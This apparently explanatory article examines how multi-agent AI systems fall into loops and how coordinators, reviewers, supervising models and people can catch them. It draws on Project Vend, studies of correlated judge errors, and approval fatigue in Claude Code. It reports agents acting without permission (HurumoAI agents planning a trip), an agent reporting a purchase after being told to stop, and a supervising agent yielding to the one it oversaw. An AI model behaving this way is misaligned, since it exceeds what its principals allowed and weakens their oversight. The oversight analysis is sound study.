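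Mixing has a less predictable effect on echoing. These are the rates that human readers found in Luo and Laban's conversations before the change of labels:

| Client's model | Responder: GPT-4o mini | Responder: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Responder: Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

In these tests, which model played the client affected echoing more than whether the two models differed. When GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek swapped roles, the echoing rate changed from 63 to 12 percent. Mixed pairs echoed less on average than pairs of copies (33 percent against 47 percent), but Qwen echoed more with DeepSeek than with a copy of itself.

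Mixing models can also make a client's character less consistent. For each conversation, Luo and Laban found the other conversation with the most similar client messages. With two copies of GPT-4o mini, the closest match had the same assigned character 96 percent of the time. With GPT-4o mini as the client and DeepSeek as the responder, this fell to 50 percent.

The bakery usually can't choose the mill's model, but it can test several models as its own buyer, against more than one kind of seller, and pick the one that keeps acting for the bakery.

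## Supervisors: programs, models and people

The bakery can choose a steadier model for its agent, but that agent still judges the conversation as a participant, with sixty compliments in its history. A supervisor is outside the conversation and can redirect or end it. Developers also use "supervisor" for agents that only assign or check work, and those agents may be unable to stop a loop.

### Three different jobs

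| Role | What it sees | When it acts | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The overall task and each agent's reports | Before each turn or assignment | Choose who works next, and on what |
| Reviewer | A piece of work and the criteria for it | After each draft | Accept the work or send it back |
| Supervisor | The record of messages and actions | At set intervals, or when something triggers it | Pause, redirect or end the exchange |

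Suppose the bakery wants a leaflet. The coordinator asks one agent to write it and another to look up the prices. The reviewer compares the draft with the price list. The supervisor stops the work when it notices that the last three drafts differ only in their adjectives. One agent can do all three jobs, but only if the developer allows it to assign tasks, check drafts and stop the work.

A coordinator can easily become part of a loop, because its job is to find the next task to assign. Cemri and colleagues describe a coordinator that needed the first ten songs of a playlist and asked a music agent for one song at a time over ten rounds, although a single request could have fetched all ten.

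Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a reviewer told only to check whether work is good will approve whatever it receives. If the reviewer has strict criteria that the writer can't meet, the draft can go back and forth indefinitely. The guide recommends a maximum number of rounds, after which the program asks a person to step in or returns the best attempt with a warning.

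The same guide suggests that when agents react to each other's entries in a shared file, one agent should be appointed to decide when the file contains a good enough answer. That agent is closer to a supervisor, provided the program stops once the agent decides the answer is good enough.

### What coordinators and reviewers achieve

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, the largest comparison of team structures, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure. They estimated from the logs how much extra work coordination failures caused, on a scale where a single agent scores 1. Teams under a central coordinator scored 4.4, teams of peers that talked to each other 7.8, and teams whose agents worked separately 17.2.

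The gap between 4.4 and 17.2 overstates the coordinator's benefit. With separate agents, the program just joined their answers together, and nothing compared them. The teams' failure rates on whole tasks were also much closer, at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences, such as efficiency, the extra-work score did not significantly predict success.

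The coordinated teams used 285 percent more tokens than a single agent, and the peers used 263 percent more. The coordinated teams scored 81 percent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, but 50 percent lower on planning tasks in the game Minecraft. A single agent did one of those tasks in three steps: it looked up a recipe, moved the material and made the wall. The coordinator gave the recipe to one agent and had another check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

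Reviewers benefited more clearly from better criteria. ChatDev, the simulated software company, already had agents reviewing its programs, but they often checked little more than whether the code compiled, and they approved a chess program that accepted illegal moves. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the user's overall aims, ChatDev's success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points with the same model. The success rate measures finished tasks, so it doesn't show how many loops the check prevented.

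### Who should do the supervising

A program, a model or a person can supervise, and each recognises different failures:

| | Fixed program | Supervising model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a check | Almost nothing | About 1 cent to read ten messages | About $1 for two minutes |
| Delay | None worth counting | Seconds | Minutes to hours |
| Can recognise | Limits, errors, repeated actions, an unchanged order | Reworded thanks, drift, rising hostility | Also aims that nobody wrote down |
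| Tends to miss | Whatever its rules leave out | Mistakes it shares with the agents | Rare problems among many routine ones |

The costs assume 300-token messages at the prices used earlier, and a wage of $30 an hour. A model that rereads the whole conversation every 10 turns would read 165,000 tokens by turn 100, for about 50 cents. The conversation costs about $5, so supervision adds about 10% to the cost.

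A supervising model costs less to run if a program decides when to call it. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, built a supervisor of this kind for a team of agents that researches difficult questions. A program without a language model checks for errors, repetitive actions and very long tool results. When it finds one, it calls the supervising model, which can correct the error, suggest another approach or shorten the result. The model can also approve the repetition if the agent is making progress, which a simple repetition test can't do.

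Average use fell 30 percent, from about 528,000 tokens per task to 371,000, and the team still solved 51 percent of tasks. The saving is net of the tokens the supervisor read and wrote, about 15 percent of the total. The supervisor delayed each task by less than a minute and a half.

Little of this saving seems to come from breaking loops. It fell to 16 percent when long results were not shortened, but stayed at about 31 percent when the advice on repetitive behaviour was removed. Without that advice, the agents solved about four fewer tasks out of 165, which could be chance. The study therefore supports using a lightweight program to decide when to call a compute-heavy supervisor, but it is weak evidence that the supervisor's advice can get agents out of a loop. The supervisor also has no option to end the run, so the system still needs a hard limit.

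### When two checks make the same mistake

Suppose a supervisor checks every 10 turns and catches 80 percent of the loops it sees. After the check at turn 10, 20 percent of loops are still running. If the errors at turn 20 are independent of the earlier ones, the supervisor misses a fifth of that fifth, which leaves 4 percent. If it makes the same mistake about the same conversations, all 20 percent are still running. In general,

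missed twice = m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

where m is the share missed at one check and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, 12 percent of loops get past both checks.

Checks are likely to be highly correlated when the same model rereads a conversation as it grows. If the model mistakes the flour agents' compliments for good customer relations at turn 10, it will probably do so again at turn 20. If it never recognises a certain kind of loop, no number of checks will help.

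Using a different model as a supervisor may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This happened more often if the models shared a developer or base architecture, but also if both were accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

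Newer studies of models that judge other models' answers are even less encouraging. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different, cheaper kind of automated judge, and the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Some of these shared errors may come from vague grading rules or disagreements among the human graders, but the study couldn't separate the causes. None of this research tested loop detection, but it makes 4 percent look optimistic for two language models, even from different companies.

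Giving the second check different evidence is probably a better way to make its errors independent. The tone of the compliments can't affect a program that reads only the order record.

### The shop's chief executive

Seymour Cash, the agent that spent nights exchanging praise with the shopkeeper Claudius, was supposed to restrain Claudius. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs appointed Cash in the second phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic described in December 2025, because Claudius kept giving discounts and free items. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to report back in a chat channel for the two agents. Cash also told Claudius that every financial decision needed Cash's approval.

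Discounts then fell by about 80 percent, and giveaways by half. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, or 89 percent of the total. That rate alone doesn't prove that Cash was too lenient, since many of the requests may have been reasonable. But the number of refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some of the generosity seems to have continued in those forms.

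It's unclear whether Cash caused the fall in discounts, because Claudius also got newer models and better tools in this phase. Anthropic suspects the shop may have started making money despite Cash, its chief executive.

Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, describes how Cash became less strict. Cash would insist on the profit margin, Claudius would reply that this customer was in a difficult situation, and Cash would allow an exception. After enough messages, the two agents held the same view. Petersson guesses that hours of talk filled each agent's context with the other's messages instead of outside information, and that both went back to being the helpful assistants they were trained to be.

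The same process could explain the nights of "eternal transcendence". Cash, the agent in charge of Claudius, was also the other participant in the loop.

Cash and Claudius shared blind spots, which Anthropic attributes to their common underlying model. When an engineer proposed fixing the price of onions for January, Claudius saw no problem, and Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

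Using the same model probably wasn't the only fault, though. Cash also took part in the conversation, and every report from Claudius gave it something to answer. Suppose a fresh copy of the model had read the log once, with the ability to close the channel but not to reply. It would have known no more about onions than Cash did, but it couldn't have kept the conversation going.

More forceful prompts eventually stopped the nightly conversations. Making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them helped the business more than Cash did, and so did adding a separate merchandise agent with a clearly defined job. Latent Space reports that Cash and Claudius divide the work better with a newer Claude Sonnet model, but Cash still gives orders by message. It once told Claudius not to buy something when Claudius was already at the checkout. Blocking the purchase tool would have stopped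 the purchase immediately, but Claudius didn't see the message in time and reported that it had bought the item.

### A chief executive without controls

Anthropic tried a chief executive agent again in its August 2026 research, in which groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some groups were told simply to form teams, and others had set roles such as programming or testing. In a third version, one agent was chief executive and the rest were told to take assignments from it.

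Changing the instructions made little difference. Every version of them produced a bad game, with a baffling interface and a pace no human could follow. A modest improvement in management wouldn't show when every game fails, so the games are a poor test of it. Changing the model made a visible difference. In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 code changes and those on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, and both groups closed few of them. Agents on newer models closed most of theirs.

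This chief executive's job was to hand out assignments, and Anthropic mentions no power to reject code or stop an agent. The result is therefore weak evidence about real supervision. A better test would compare groups where one agent can freeze another's access to the code with groups whose chief executive has only the title.

### When to call a person

A human supervisor doesn't help without a way to stop the agents. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a startup, HurumoAI, where all the other workers were agents. Newser's *Startup Founder Goes All-In on AI Workers, Chaos Ensues* recounts what happened when Ratliff joked in the group chat that the agents' talk of hiking sounded like a company trip. They posted 150 messages in two hours, discussing dates, venues and how hard various hikes were. Any incoming message triggered the agents, so a message asking them to stop would have triggered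 them too. According to Futurism, they were organising the trip in Ratliff's absence and without permission.

The program should therefore pause the exchange before calling the person. Otherwise, if the agents send a message every 30 seconds and the baker takes eight hours to answer, the baker will come back to 960 more messages.

Most loops don't need a person. A program can end the flour agents' exchange of thanks and log that it did. A person should decide when the agents' instructions conflict, when the next action would be hard to undo, or when the agents keep failing. Agents in the migration experiment asked for a person when their instructions conflicted. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can have an automatic reviewer approve its actions, but it goes back to asking the user after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

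People also need to know whom to call. Fortune (2026) reports that the software company ClickUp has a chart listing every agent with a named owner, whom the agent messages when it needs information. A dashboard shows what each agent costs to run, including one that costs $9 per run. The dispute over late flour has two owners, so the baker can't settle it alone but can stop the bakery's side of the exchange.

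The message to the person should state the decision they need to make, so that they don't have to read sixty messages to find it. The baker's might read: "The flour came two days late. We have withheld $100, and the mill has added a $150 fee. Your agent wants to withhold another $225. I have paused the dispute. You can approve the $225, offer to drop both charges, or phone the mill. If you don't answer by noon tomorrow, the dispute stays paused and Friday's order goes ahead." The amounts should come from the payment records, and the last few messages can go underneath for anyone who wants to check.

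### How alarms wear out attention

Even a good supervisor can raise too many false alarms. Suppose a large mill's agents hold 10,000 exchanges a day, and 100 of them are loops. A supervisor that catches 80 percent of the loops and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other exchanges will raise 80 real alarms and 198 false ones. When about seven alarms in ten are false, the person receiving them will soon stop reading them carefully.

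Alerting the person only when a second check agrees would cut the 278 alarms to 64 real ones and about 4 false ones, if the errors in the two checks are independent. If the supervisor makes the same mistakes on both checks, the person still gets all 278.

The best figures on what happens to people who get too many requests come from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure doesn't show how many bad ones get through.

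Hyrax, in an article on Anthropic's results, reports a test in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while an automatic classifier stopped 89 percent. The testers blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue clearly matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people missed five out of six dangerous commands even when fresh. The test concerned single commands, and people may be better at spotting a conversation that has gone wrong.

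Users are much less likely to approve plans, and reject 39 percent of them. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but they suggest that people read a plan before they answer. The baker might therefore do better to approve one plan a month. It could let the agent spend up to $1,200 on flour and withhold up to a tenth for late deliveries, and the baker would hear from the agent only when an action would exceed those limits.
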